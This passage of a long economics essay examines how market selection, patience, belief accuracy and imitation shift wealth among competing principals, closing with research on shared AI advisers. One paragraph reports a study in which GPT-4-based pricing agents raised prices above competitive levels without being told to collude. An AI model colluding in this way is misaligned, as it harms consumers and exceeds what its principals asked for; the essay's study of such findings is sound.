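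It can also take a very long time before the Kelly investor is almost certain to be ahead. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that risky ventures take especially long, while a moderate number of plays can be enough when risk is low. In the market shown in the table above, an investor with R of 1 has only a 73% chance of being ahead of one with R of 2 after 100 years, and it takes nearly 700 years for that chance to reach 95%.

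### Principals who spend along the way

The poverty reliever wants to help people in every generation, so it has to decide how much to spend each year. Frank Ramsey analysed this choice in 1928. In the version that allows for impatience, the *Ramsey rule* is

growth of spending = (return − impatience) / R

Impatience is the yearly rate at which the principal discounts future benefits simply because they come later. The rule follows from comparing a dollar spent now with the same dollar invested and spent next year. The principal should save more if spending next year would do more good after discounting, and save less if it would do less. Under the best plan, both options do equal good after discounting. R appears in the rule because it measures how quickly extra spending loses value as spending grows. A principal with a high R dislikes spending little now in order to spend a lot later.

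If the return is steady and there is no final date, a principal does best by spending a constant fraction of its wealth each year, so its wealth and spending grow at the same rate. At a return of 5%, a principal with impatience of 1% and R of 1 spends 1% of its wealth a year, and its wealth grows at 4%. An equally patient principal with R of 2 spends 3%, and its wealth grows at 2%. The poverty reliever whose wealth grew at 3% while the others' grew at 5% acted like a principal with impatience of 2% and R of 1.

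These differences don't fade with time. In Tjalling Koopmans's 1965 extension of Ramsey's model, the return on capital falls as an economy accumulates more of it. An optimal plan settles at the stock of capital where the return equals the rate of population growth plus the planner's impatience. Planners who differ in impatience therefore settle at different stocks, so each degree of impatience has its own turnpike.

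Spending also weakens the portfolio theorem. Dybvig and colleagues found no convergence when the investor withdraws money for consumption. *Turnpike Property and Convergence Rate for an Investment and Consumption Model* (2018) considers investors who value both spending along the way and final wealth. In some cases their portfolios approach Merton's constant share, but in others the risky share still depends on the investor's wealth, even when the horizon is very distant.

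### Where the three principals end up

The accumulator's aim of owning as much as possible is ambiguous. It follows the growth-maximizing strategy only if it wants something like the highest typical wealth. If it wants the highest average wealth, its R is 0, and its best strategy under Merton's formula is to borrow without limit, which would almost certainly ruin it.

The museum founder can postpone all its spending, so it saves as much as the accumulator does. Its portfolio depends on what kind of museums it wants. If each new museum adds less than the one before, so that doubling its wealth halves the value of an extra dollar, its R is 1 and it should invest exactly as the accumulator does. If it mainly wants one great museum and has less use for anything beyond that, its R is higher and it should take less risk.

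The poverty reliever can hold the same portfolio as the accumulator and still grow more slowly. Suppose the safe rate in the table's market is 2%, the accumulator and the poverty reliever both have R of 1, and the founder has R of 2. The accumulator and the poverty reliever then each put 125% of their wealth in the risky asset. The accumulator grows at about 5.1% a year and the founder at 4.3%, while the poverty reliever grows at 3.1% because it gives away 2% of its wealth a year. Changing its portfolio could not close the gap with the accumulator, because it already invests for maximum growth. It would have to stop giving, which makes sense only if it is willing to delay helping today's poor.

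## How market selection shifts wealth towards some strategies

The examples so far have mostly taken returns as given. But when principals trade, each one's saving and investing changes the prices the others face, and wealth moves between them through those prices. The *market selection hypothesis* is that this movement eventually leaves the wealth with those who make the best decisions. Economists first made this claim about firms and later about investors.

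### From better than rivals to best of all

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian set out to explain how an economy behaves without assuming that anyone maximizes profits. He argued that "maximize profits" is not a usable instruction under uncertainty. If one action has a higher average profit and another has a smaller risk of loss, neither is the maximum. But whatever their reasoning, firms survive if they make profits and disappear if they make losses.

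In Alchian's example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Anyone who knows which road has them can predict where people will still be travelling, although no traveller planned the result. If the stations move to another road, the pattern of traffic changes even though no driver changes route.

Alchian also warned against inferring skill from survival, using an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. In it, a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops once both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing. So we can infer little about skill from a fortune that has lasted a century until we know how many fortunes started out.

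For Alchian, a firm only had to do better than its actual rivals to survive. In 1951, Stephen Enke made the stronger claim that where firms compete actively, the survivors will be those that have come close to the optimum through luck or skill. He concluded that economists can make predictions as if every firm knew how to maximize its long-run profits. Milton Friedman used the same argument in 1953 to defend the assumption of profit maximization. Unlike Alchian's argument, this one requires that some firm has tried the best strategy and that this strategy remains the best while the others disappear.

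The second condition is doubtful. Blume and Easley describe a model by Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter in which firms grow by reinvesting their profits and the profit-maximizers take over. But prices in that model never change, and Nelson and Winter noted that the ranking of strategies by profit may depend on market conditions. For example, firms that save labour by burning more fuel may earn the most while they are few, but they drive up the price of fuel as they expand. Tjalling Koopmans argued in 1957 that if economists believe in profit maximization because of natural selection, they should model the selection itself.

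Blume and Easley (2002) modeled market selection with prices that respond as capital moves between firms. If their model economy settles down, only profit-maximizers remain. But it may never settle down, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones while it is still changing.

In 1999, Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner concluded that, after a long time, practically all surviving firms will be ones that did not maximize profits. A firm that maximizes profits, meaning the expected present value of its dividends, keeps only a limited reserve and pays out the rest, because its owners prefer money sooner. Suppose a firm has $10 million and each year gains $1 million with probability 0.6 or loses $1 million with probability 0.4. If it keeps all its gains, its chance of ever going bankrupt is (0.4/0.6)¹⁰, or 1.7%. If it pays out everything above $10 million, a long enough run of losses will eventually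 bankrupt it.

This result is about firms, but the owners of the bankrupt firm still have the dividends it paid them. A principal can outlive any number of the firms it owns, so for principals we need to look at how their total wealth changes.

### How bets move wealth between owners

Suppose each year the economy ends up in one of several states, such as a wet year or a dry one. An *Arrow security* pays one dollar if a particular state occurs and nothing otherwise. Economists call markets *complete* if owners can trade such a security for every state, which lets them bet on any state.

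Let owner i save a fraction βᵢ of its wealth each year and put a share αᵢ(s) of those savings on state s. If s occurs, the owner's wealth is multiplied by

βᵢ × αᵢ(s) / price of s

All owners pay the same price, so it cancels out when we compare two of them. If state s has true probability ρ(s), the logarithm of i's wealth relative to j's changes each year, on average, by

[ln βᵢ − I(αᵢ)] − [ln βⱼ − I(αⱼ)], where I(α) = Σ ρ(s) × ln(ρ(s)/α(s))

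The quantity I is the *relative entropy*, which measures how far the bets are from the true probabilities. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. An owner's share therefore grows fastest if the owner saves as much as possible and divides the savings in proportion to the true probabilities.

A trader following the Kelly rule for a market divides its savings among possible states in proportion to their probabilities. It puts half its savings on a state that occurs half the time, whatever the securities cost, so it gets more of them when they are cheap. In 1992 Blume and Easley showed that if only one trader has the highest expected growth rate of wealth share, that trader eventually owns everything. No trader has a higher rate than one who bets in proportion to the true probabilities and saves at least as much as anyone else.

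The formula depends on the bets an owner places, not on its beliefs. An owner that knows the true odds but refuses certain bets on moral grounds loses share exactly as fast as one that places the same bets out of ignorance.

Selection also changes prices. When everyone saves the same fraction, the price of each security is the average of the traders' bets, weighted by wealth. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, point out that these weights change exactly as the probabilities of rival hypotheses do under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Prices can therefore become more accurate even if no trader learns, but in this model they cannot become more accurate than the best-informed trader's beliefs.

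### The survival index

Few owners follow a fixed rule. Suppose instead that each chooses its saving and its bets to get as much value as it can from its spending over an endless future. Owner i values spending next year at βᵢ times the same spending now, so a β of 0.98 means impatience of about 2% a year. It also has its own beliefs ρᵢ about the probabilities of the states, which are independent from year to year and never change. Its *survival index* is

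sᵢ = ln βᵢ − I(ρᵢ)

An owner with logarithmic utility saves the fraction βᵢ and bets its beliefs, so the index follows directly from the earlier formula. For other owners, the derivation starts from the fact that in complete markets people trade until no further exchange would benefit both sides. Let c be an owner's spending after t years, u′(c) the value it places on one more dollar of spending, and p the probability it originally gave to the sequence of states that has occurred. Trade then ensures that

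uᵢ′(cᵢ) / uⱼ′(cⱼ) = constant × (βⱼ/βᵢ)ᵗ × pⱼ/pᵢ

Owner i spends less in circumstances it thought unlikely or cares less about because they are far off, and it values an extra dollar more in them. The logarithm of the right-hand side grows by sⱼ − sᵢ a year on average, so if i has the lower index, the ratio on the left must increase without limit.

That can happen only if an extra dollar becomes worthless to j or its value to i grows without limit. For the dollar to become worthless to j, j would have to grow rich without limit, which is impossible if the economy's total output has a ceiling. So in such an economy, the dollar's value to i must grow without limit, which means that i's spending shrinks towards zero. The same happens to every owner whose index is below the highest one.

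The shape of u, which describes an owner's attitude to risk, no longer appears in the result. *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs* (Massari, 2017) confirms that it affects how fast an owner vanishes but not whether it does. Risk attitude matters in Merton's formula, under which wealth grows fastest for investors with a relative risk aversion R of 1, because his investors could buy an asset that always paid a premium for taking risk. But if total output never varies and everyone judges the odds correctly, prices equal the true probabilities and bets pay no premium, so neither cautious nor bold owners take them.

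The purpose of spending doesn't affect selection either, because a dollar spent on a museum enters the equations in the same way as a dollar spent on vaccinations. If the person founding a museum and the person relieving poverty are equally patient and have equally accurate beliefs, neither will displace the other.

Even when owners tie for the highest index, they may not all keep substantial shares of wealth. Suppose two equally patient owners bet on a fair coin, and one believes that heads has probability 0.55 while the other believes 0.45. Their indices are equal, but they keep betting against each other, so their relative wealth follows a random walk, and each will repeatedly come to own nearly everything. Blume and Easley show that with four or more states, an owner tied for the highest index may even vanish. To keep substantial shares, owners therefore need to grow equally fast and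 avoid large bets against each other.

### A patient owner with wrong beliefs

A more patient owner can gain wealth relative to one with more accurate beliefs. Suppose two owners, A and B, bet every year on a fair coin. A knows it is fair, while B is more patient but thinks heads has probability 0.55.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor β | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Believed probability of heads | 0.50 | 0.55 |
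| ln β | −0.0408 | −0.0202 |
| Relative entropy | 0 | 0.0050 |
| Survival index | −0.0408 | −0.0252 |

B's relative entropy is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.55) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.45), or 0.0050. B has the higher index, so it takes over despite its mistake. In a typical year A gains about 0.5% on B by betting better, but loses about 2.1% by spending 4% of its wealth while B spends 2%.

Suppose A and B both have logarithmic utility and spend the same amount in the first year. B's spending then typically reaches 100 times A's after ln(100)/0.0156, or about 295 years. The ratio also depends on luck with the coin, and there is about a two-thirds chance that it lies between 18 and 560 at that point. If they start with equal wealth instead, A spends twice as much as B at first, and B's spending typically takes about 340 years to reach 100 times A's.

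B could believe that heads has a probability of about 0.60 and still keep up with A. If the two begin with equal wealth, the price of the security that pays on heads starts near 0.525 and then converges to 0.55. Selection has made the market less accurate because the better forecaster saved less.

### The most patient owner ends up with the capital

Frank Ramsey suggested in 1928 that differences in patience would divide society into a thrifty class living in plenty and an improvident class living at subsistence. Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980. In his model, households earn wages and can own capital, but they cannot borrow against future wages. The return on capital falls as the economy accumulates more of it.

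Suppose three households have impatience of 1%, 2% and 3% a year. As long as the return on capital exceeds 1%, the first household wants its spending to grow, so it keeps saving. Its saving adds to the capital stock and lowers the return, which settles at 1% in the long run. The other two would rather spend now than wait for a return that low, so they end up with no capital and live on their wages.

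Koopmans's planners each had a different best stock of capital because each ran a separate economy. Owners who share an economy face the same return, so only the most patient owner's plan can last. The households that lose their capital do not starve, so this outcome is milder than vanishing in Blume and Easley's sense, but they have no capital left to fund projects such as a museum.

The result depends on patience staying fixed as wealth changes. Robert Lucas and Nancy Stokey showed in 1984 that different owners can all keep wealth if each becomes less patient as they get richer. A progressive tax on income from capital can have a similar effect, since it cuts the return most for those who own most.

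### When the survival index gives the wrong answer

Blume and Easley (2010), in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics*, state that selection for correct beliefs holds when markets are complete, everyone discounts the future equally, and total consumption has a limit. The coin example dropped equal discounting, and dropping either of the other conditions can also let a mistaken owner win.

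Consider growth first. When output rises without limit, R affects survival because, under the Ramsey rule, it influences how much an owner saves. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, accordingly includes R in the survival index, along with patience and accuracy. If output grows steadily at rate g and each owner has a constant R, a calculation by Blume and Easley amounts to using the index

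ln β − I(ρ) − R × g

The last term can reverse the result of the coin example. Suppose the economy grows at 2% a year, A still has R of 1, and B has R of 2. A's index is now −0.061 and B's is −0.065, so A wins. B is more patient in the narrow sense, but it expects to be richer later, so it has less reason to save. A overtakes B when growth exceeds about 1.6%. In a shrinking economy, the same term favours owners with a high R.

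Even these results depend on R. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) proves that, among owners who differ only in their beliefs, the better forecaster takes over if either total output or R has an upper limit. If both can rise indefinitely, a worse forecaster may keep a lasting share. When R is very high, two owners can spend almost the same amount yet value an extra dollar very differently, so their spending need not diverge as their disagreement grows.

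The standard model also uses the single number R for two attitudes, one to risk and one to uneven spending over time. Economists separate the two with recursive preferences. According to *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs* (Majumdar, 2026), Jaroslav Borovička showed in 2020 that with these preferences an owner with less accurate beliefs can dominate if owners dislike risk more than uneven spending.

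Incomplete markets let mistaken owners survive for the simpler reason that nobody can bet against them. In an example from Blume and Easley, two owners can save only by buying one asset. One knows that the asset will double their money, and the other always expects it to triple. Both have R of ½, so in this example the first saves 25% of its wealth each period and the second saves 37.5%. They earn the same return, so the optimist's wealth grows by 50% relative to the other's each period. If they start with equal wealth, the owner with correct beliefs holds less than 2% of the total after ten periods. If the two could bet on whether the money would double or triple, the optimist would lose.

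The optimist wins here because its mistake makes it save more. A logarithmic investor saves the same fraction whatever return it expects, so the same mistake would not have helped it. Alvaro Sandroni found more generally that logarithmic investors with correct beliefs do well even in incomplete markets.

One well-known argument for the survival of mistaken investors fails. J. Bradford De Long and colleagues argued in 1991 that overconfident traders take more risk and earn higher average returns, so a lucky few could raise the group's share of wealth even though almost every member's share falls. Blume and Easley reply that this works only with infinitely many traders. In any finite group, even the lucky traders' shares eventually fall, and the group's share goes to zero. A few big winners raise the average return, as in Samuelson's gamble, where one player in 1,024 won every round.

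Owners who decline to bet do better. Scott Condie studied traders who distrust uncertain odds and plan for the worst of several possible sets of probabilities. If total output is certain, these traders can hold safe portfolios and keep their share of wealth indefinitely, even alongside traders who know the true odds. If total output is risky, someone has to bear the risk and earns a premium for it, and the distrustful traders' share shrinks towards zero. A very cautious owner therefore needs a safe investment that returns as much as others earn to keep its share.

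*Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (Zhang, 2026) describes another way mistaken traders can survive. Disciplined traders profit from others' mistakes, while careless traders benefit from the more accurate prices that disciplined trading produces. If differences in cost are moderate, the two types settle at a stable mix. But the model assumes these benefits instead of deriving them from trade. Blume and Easley earlier criticized such models for adopting equations from evolutionary game theory with little economic justification.

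### Learning fast enough to survive

An investor with wrong beliefs can learn, so whether it keeps its wealth may depend on how quickly it does. Majumdar considers an investor whose forecast of economic growth is too high in some years and too low in others. If this investor has the same preferences and discount rate as one with correct beliefs, its share of wealth goes to zero exactly when the sum of its squared errors grows without limit, so opposite errors do not cancel out. An error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t is small enough to prevent this, because the sum of 1/t² is finite, but one that shrinks in proportion to 1/√t is not, even though it also approaches zero.

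Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, reach a similar conclusion about learning algorithms. Computer scientists judge such algorithms by their *regret*, which here means the growth in log wealth that an investor missed by not using the best fixed bets from the start. For any two investors n and m, at any time,

wealth ratio of n to m = starting ratio × exp(regret of m − regret of n)

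An investor therefore survives only if its regret never exceeds any rival's by more than some fixed amount. A good algorithm's regret grows with the logarithm of time, so its average regret per period goes to zero. A Bayesian investor starts with a list of hypotheses and updates its confidence in them by Bayes' rule. If the list is finite and includes the truth, the investor's expected regret stays below a fixed limit, so it can still take the algorithm's whole share of wealth.

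The Bayesian loses this advantage if the truth is missing from its list of hypotheses, however close the nearest one is. Its regret then grows in proportion to time, and the algorithm drives it out of the market. Small random errors in updating have a similar effect. Easley and colleagues propose switching to the algorithm when the Bayesian method falls too far behind it, which limits the losses when the list omits the truth.

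Selection on learning speed can be slow. An investor who must estimate d unknown quantities has regret of about (d/2) × ln T after T periods, so the wealth of a rival with one fewer unknown grows by a factor of roughly √T relative to that investor's. That factor takes about 10,000 periods to reach 100, compared with 295 in the coin example. Small differences in learning between competent investors may therefore matter much less than differences in how much they spend.

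Investors can also learn from prices. *The Wisdom of the Crowd in Dynamic Economies* (Dindo and Massari, 2019) models a market where some traders form beliefs by averaging their own fixed opinion with the one implied by market prices. Two traders with opposite biases can then both survive, because the market corrects part of each one's error. Prices also become more accurate than any single trader's opinion, which selection alone cannot achieve.

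### Productivity gaps that persist

Firms in the same industry differ widely in efficiency, which suggests that competition does not quickly eliminate all but the best. In a 2011 review, the economist Chad Syverson reported that in a typical, narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity made almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th percentile. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found that the same ratio averaged more than five to one in China and India.

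Productivity gaps also persist across an industry, even though individual plants change position fairly quickly, because new gaps keep opening. According to Syverson's review, plants typically keep 60% to 80% of their productivity lead or lag from one year to the next, so a lag would shrink to between 8% and 33% of its original size in five years. The survival index describes plants poorly because it assumes that traits never change.

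Less productive plants are more likely to close, so selection does occur among them. But Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson found in 2008 that selection acts on profitability, which also depends on the prices a plant can charge. They studied goods that hardly differ between makers, such as ready-mixed concrete. Concrete is expensive to transport, so an inefficient plant with customers nearby can outlast a more efficient one far away. Selection may also have weakened. Ryan Decker and colleagues reported in 2020 that the growth of American businesses had become less responsive to their productivity since the 1980s.

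These findings fit Alchian's version of the claim better than Enke's or Friedman's. They do not measure how fast wealth moves between owners, who can sell shares in an inefficient plant and buy shares in a better one. Owners trading in financial markets face few of the obstacles that a concrete plant faces, so selection among owners could be faster. But because owners can switch so easily, they may have no lasting disadvantage for selection to act on.

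### What selection does to the three principals

Selection acts most strongly on the rate at which a principal spends. The poverty reliever gives money away, so its ln β is −0.0202, compared with zero for the accumulator, which saves everything. Over centuries, that gap alone leaves the poverty reliever with a negligible share of wealth. The museum founder loses share only once it starts building.

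Accurate forecasts are the next factor, and they can offset a good deal of spending. An accumulator that thought a fair coin landed on heads 60% of the time would lose its whole advantage over a well-informed poverty reliever. If neither makes such errors, their spending determines which one gains wealth share. Refusing profitable loans on principle reduces a competitor's share in the same way as a forecasting error.

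Attitude to risk can decide who survives when output keeps growing or some bets are impossible, but it has no effect on survival when markets are complete and output has a ceiling. Real economies have grown for two centuries and nobody can insure against everything, so principals should expect attitude to risk to matter.

Selection does not act on what the money is for, except where the purpose changes one of these other traits.

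## Copying rivals and using the same AI advisers

Copying can spread a better strategy much faster than selection does, and a simple model shows by how much. Suppose a share x of all wealth follows the faster of two strategies, and g is the gap between their growth rates. Under selection alone, x rises each year by about

g × x × (1 − x)

Suppose that principals are equally rich and can copy each other. Each year, every principal looks at one other, chosen at random, and if the other has the faster strategy, adopts it with probability c. The share x of principals using the faster strategy then rises by about c × x × (1 − x) a year, which gives the same curve as selection but at a different speed. Going from 10% to 90% takes ln(81)/g years under selection, where g is the growth gap, and ln(81)/c years under copying. With a growth gap of two percentage points, selection takes about 220 years.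 If one in five of those who see the faster strategy copies it, copying takes about 22.

This assumes that principals can tell which strategy is better. *A contingency perspective on imitation strategies* (Posen and colleagues, 2020) describes "copy-the-best" imitation, in which a firm picks the best performer it can observe and copies some of its practices. But the best performer may only have been lucky. After ten rounds of Samuelson's gamble, the richest of several thousand players would probably be someone who staked everything and won every time. Anyone who copied that player would typically lose 10% a round.

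Principals who can't observe performance at all may simply do what most others do. Suppose 60% of them use strategy A and 40% use B, and each year everyone asks three others at random and adopts the strategy most of them use. The share using A rises to 65% after one year and 97% after five. A would spread just as fast if B were the better strategy, because no one's choice depends on performance.

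### Three pressures towards sameness

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) why organizations in the same field become so similar. They described three pressures that can spread a practice even if it isn't efficient.

Organizations can come to resemble each other in three ways. The first is coercion, by the state or by a larger organization on which others depend. A bank that lends only to firms with a certain kind of accounts pushes its borrowers to adopt them. The second is imitation under uncertainty. DiMaggio and Powell describe a public television station that reorganized into divisions on the advice of consultants. Its executives doubted that the new structure was more efficient, but they expected it to impress the companies they dealt with. The third is professional norms. Managers who trained at the same schools tend to regard the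 same practices as proper.

DiMaggio and Powell also argued that early adopters of a practice usually want better results, while later ones often want to look respectable. So the popularity of a practice is poor evidence that it works, especially once most organizations have adopted it.

### Did company law converge?

Company law has been under all three pressures. In *The End of History for Corporate Law* (2001), Hansmann and Kraakman point out that by about 1900 every major commercial country offered businesses the same basic form. A company was a legal person owned by its investors, with limited liability, transferable shares and a board that oversaw its managers. Before 1800 only a handful of specially chartered companies had combined these features.

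Hansmann and Kraakman thought the remaining dispute, over whose interests managers should serve, was ending too. Under their "standard model", shareholders have ultimate control, the law protects small shareholders from large ones, and workers and customers rely on contracts and regulation. In their view, the alternatives had lost their appeal. American faith in public-spirited managers had faded as the conglomerates failed, and Germany's system of giving workers up to half the seats on supervisory boards had not spread.

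They described a convergence in strategy and did not claim that people's values had changed. On their account, all thoughtful people want companies to serve society as a whole, and the new agreement was that making managers answer to shareholders is the best way to achieve this.

In *A Theory of Path Dependence in Corporate Ownership and Governance*, Bebchuk and Roe (1999) had already explained why differences might last. Living standards and business practices in the advanced economies had become similar since the Second World War, but corporate ownership had not. Most large American companies had no controlling shareholder, while 85% of the largest German ones had a shareholder with at least a quarter of the votes.

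Part of Bebchuk and Roe's explanation is that people who benefit from an arrangement can block changes to it. In an invented example, a company is worth $100 million, and a family with 40% of the shares diverts $10 million of that to itself. The family has $46 million (the $10 million plus 40% of the remaining $90 million). If it gave up control, the company would be worth $105 million, but the family's 40% would be worth only $42 million. The other shareholders would gain $9 million, more than enough to cover the family's $4 million loss, but Bebchuk and Roe argue that such deals often can't be arranged. Powerful owners also lobby for laws that protect their position, so the initial pattern of ownership shapes laws that then preserve it.

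The rest of their explanation, which does not depend on anyone's self-interest, is that the best arrangement for a company can depend on the institutions around it, just as machines helped the furniture firm only if it sold standard goods. *Convergence, Diversity, and Divergence* (Gordon 2026) gives the example of a country where banks place their own directors on company boards to watch the controlling owners. Replacing the banks' directors with independent ones would weaken supervision unless the courts and the securities regulator were strong enough to take over.

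The law has since moved a long way towards the standard model. *Reassessing the End of History* (Hutchison, 2025) studied 60 jurisdictions and found that 80% let only shareholders vote for directors, and 72% give shareholders strong powers to remove them. In 43%, directors have wider duties, for example to employees or the environment. Hutchison argues that these duties make little practical difference, because directors will put shareholders first if shareholders can dismiss them. Delaware, whose law American scholars often treat as the model for everyone, is an outlier because it makes directors harder to replace.

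Ownership has not followed. Londero's *How Are Shareholder Rights Evolving*, which summarizes OECD data, reports that the three largest shareholders together hold more than half the equity in nearly half of the world's listed companies. Governments are also copying each other in allowing shares with unequal votes, which weakens the standard model. The proportion of jurisdictions that allow them rose from 44% in 2020 to 60% in 2024, partly because countries want to attract founders who would otherwise list their companies elsewhere.

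Similar rules can also serve different purposes, so counting rules overstates convergence. Gordon describes research by Dan Puchniak and co-authors, who call the apparent spread of Anglo-American rules in Asia "faux convergence". Nearly every jurisdiction now requires some independent directors, but in China these directors supply legitimacy and government connections, and in Singapore they mediate within the families that control companies.

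Gordon suggests that global investors press companies to be "investible", meaning that insiders and the state take a predictable share, so that buyers can price the stock. Many arrangements can achieve this. He finds far less agreement on how much companies should do about climate change and other harms to outsiders. The European Union has written such duties into law, though it is now reconsidering their scope, while the American government opposes them. Countries have thus converged most on the results investors reward and least on what companies are for.

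### Countries' policies and incomes

In *Converging to Convergence*, Kremer, Willis and You (2021) tested for convergence among countries more broadly by comparing each country's income per person with its growth over the following ten years. From 1985 to 1995 incomes diverged at 0.5% a year, because richer countries tended to grow faster. From 2005 to 2015 they converged at 0.7% a year, a rate that would halve an income gap in about a century.

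Policies and institutions converged more widely. Kremer and colleagues could compare 20 measures from 1985 to 2015, including measures of investment, schooling, political institutions and taxation. On 17 of them, countries with low scores gained on those with high scores. Only credit to the private sector diverged. Of the 18 measures correlated with income in 1985, 15 moved on average towards the levels associated with rich countries.

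Eight of ten cultural measures taken from the World Values Survey have also converged since 1990, including views on inequality, the importance of family and the work ethic. This is some evidence that values can converge, which neither the biological experiments nor the models of market selection could provide. But the cause may be rising incomes rather than imitation, and a country's average answer about the importance of work is weak evidence of what a particular owner wants done with a fortune.

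It is less clear that adopting similar policies made countries grow at similar rates. Countries that scored one standard deviation higher on an index of political rights in 1985 grew, on average, 0.6 percentage points a year faster over the next decade. By 2005 the index barely predicted growth, and many other policy measures had also lost their predictive power. Kremer and colleagues suggest that policies may matter less once countries have abandoned the disastrous ones. They also raise the possibility that the original correlations were partly accidents of a small sample. If so, governments that adopted those policies to grow faster were copying what successful countries happened to share.

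Acemoglu and Molina (2022), in *Comment*, dispute that the change happened. They re-analysed the data allowing for permanent differences between countries, so that each country had its own long-run level of income. They found that 88% of countries were converging, that the pattern had not changed much over the decades, and that the benefit of democracy for growth had not weakened. But each country was converging towards its own level, which may remain far below its neighbour's. Their method is therefore less suited than the simpler comparison to testing whether countries are becoming alike, though it is better for measuring a policy's effects.

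Even then, countries can become more alike while the people in them do not. *Growing Pains?*, another comment on the study, points out that inequality within countries rose during the same years.

### Why complex strategies are hard to copy

Even a principal that has identified the best strategy may fail to copy it. In *Imitation of Complex Strategies*, Rivkin (2000) modeled strategies with many elements that affect one another. He left out patents, secrecy and retaliation, so that only complexity could protect the leader. Imitators who improved their strategies step by step soon got stuck with poor ones that no small change could improve. Others tried to copy the leader's entire strategy, but small errors greatly reduced their performance.

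In the NK model, where each part makes a random contribution that can depend on other parts, the size of those penalties depends on how much the parts interact. Suppose a strategy has 20 parts and an imitator gets one wrong. If the parts don't interact, the better of each part's two versions contributes 2/3 on average and the worse 1/3. The leader therefore scores about 0.67, compared with 0.5 for a random design, and the imitator loses 1/60, a tenth of the leader's advantage. If every part affects every other, the single mistake changes all 20 contributions to new random values, and the imitator's expected score falls to about 0.5, the same as a random design's.

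Interactions also make the mistake harder to repair. If no parts interact, an imitator that changes one part at a time can improve only by correcting the error. If every part interacts with every other, about half of the 20 possible changes would be improvements, but only one would restore the leader's strategy.

An imitator is likely to make small errors when a strategy has many parts. If it copies each of 20 parts correctly 95% of the time, it gets all 20 right only 36% of the time. Rivkin's result helps explain why some successful strategies remain unmatched even though anyone can study them, and why rivals that adopt most of the parts may gain little.

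The leader also has difficulty reproducing its strategy when it expands, but it knows more than its rivals about why the strategy works. *Reproducing Knowledge* finds in simulations that this knowledge gives the leader the largest advantage when the strategy is moderately complex, because anyone can reproduce a simple strategy and nobody can reliably reproduce a very complex one. A principal whose AI system keeps a complete record of its decisions could widen that advantage.

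### When everyone has the same adviser

Using the same AI model as a rival partly avoids this obstacle. The principal gets the same means of working out a strategy, even though it doesn't learn the strategy its rival chose. Because software can be copied without errors, principals can then become alike without observing one another. DiMaggio and Powell noticed something similar in management consulting, where a few large firms were spreading a few models of organization across the United States.

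Language models give very similar answers to questions that have no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang, Yuanjun Chai and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real users. Answers to the same request were closely alike, whether they came from one model or from different companies' models. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most of the answers compared time to a river and most of the rest compared it to a weaver.

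Models also tend to make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models guessing at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. A principal that consults two leading models therefore gets a less independent second opinion than it might expect.

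However, models from different companies have played repeated games in distinct ways. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models in tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and punished hostile ones. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this greatly lowered their scores, and Anthropic's Claude was the quickest to resume cooperating after a betrayal.

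Models' trading styles also differed with real money. In late 2025 the company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies, with the same instructions and market data. Some often bet on falling prices while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely did, and Qwen3 Max placed the largest bets. Two models made a profit and four lost money. One contest of a few weeks is too little to separate skill from luck, but it shows that models given the same instructions can choose different portfolios.

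These results are compatible if models from different companies share much of their training text but differ in the later training that shapes their behavior. Competitors who choose different models would then still tend to think of the same options, but might take different risks. Models have changed a lot since 2025, so the particular styles reported may already be out of date.

A principal can override a model's style with specific instructions. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira put language models into a simulated stock market and told some to look for undervalued shares and others to follow price trends. The models followed these instructions whether or not doing so made money. Copies of one model can thus follow quite different strategies.

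Instructions rarely cover everything, though. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish and colleagues had agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms. The agents soon charged more than competitive prices, although nobody had told them to collude. Seemingly harmless changes in the wording of their instructions affected how far prices rose above the competitive level. The museum founder and the poverty reliever will give their AI systems different goals, but if neither specifies how much to borrow or how widely to search for investments, two copies of the same model may make the same choices.

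### The best strategy or a shared habit

When an AI adviser gives competitors the same advice, it may have found the growth-maximizing strategy, or it may give that advice regardless of the situation. Competitors can't easily tell which in a market where everyone follows the advice.

Agreement among separately built models is weak evidence that a strategy is best, because the models often share mistakes. Rewording the question is a better check, since the best strategy should not change when only the phrasing does. The best check is to try an alternative and measure the result. Karim and Keon made such a comparison in their experiment and found that retesting candidates, a habit several language models shared, was not the best strategy.

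Market selection can't correct a mistake that everyone makes, because only differences between owners matter in the formula for how bets move wealth between them. If all three principals save equally and use an adviser that puts the chance of heads at 60% when the coin is fair, none of them loses share to the others. A fourth principal that saved as much and knew the true odds would gain about 2% a year on each of them, and double its wealth relative to theirs in about 34 years. Copying could spread the better strategy much faster if at least one principal had kept a different adviser and the others could tell that its success was not luck.

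## When a strategy's payoff depends on what competitors do

A strategy that produces fast growth while few competitors use it may lose its advantage once most have copied it. Other strategies work better as more competitors adopt them. In both cases, there may be no single growth-maximizing strategy.

### Fighting and yielding

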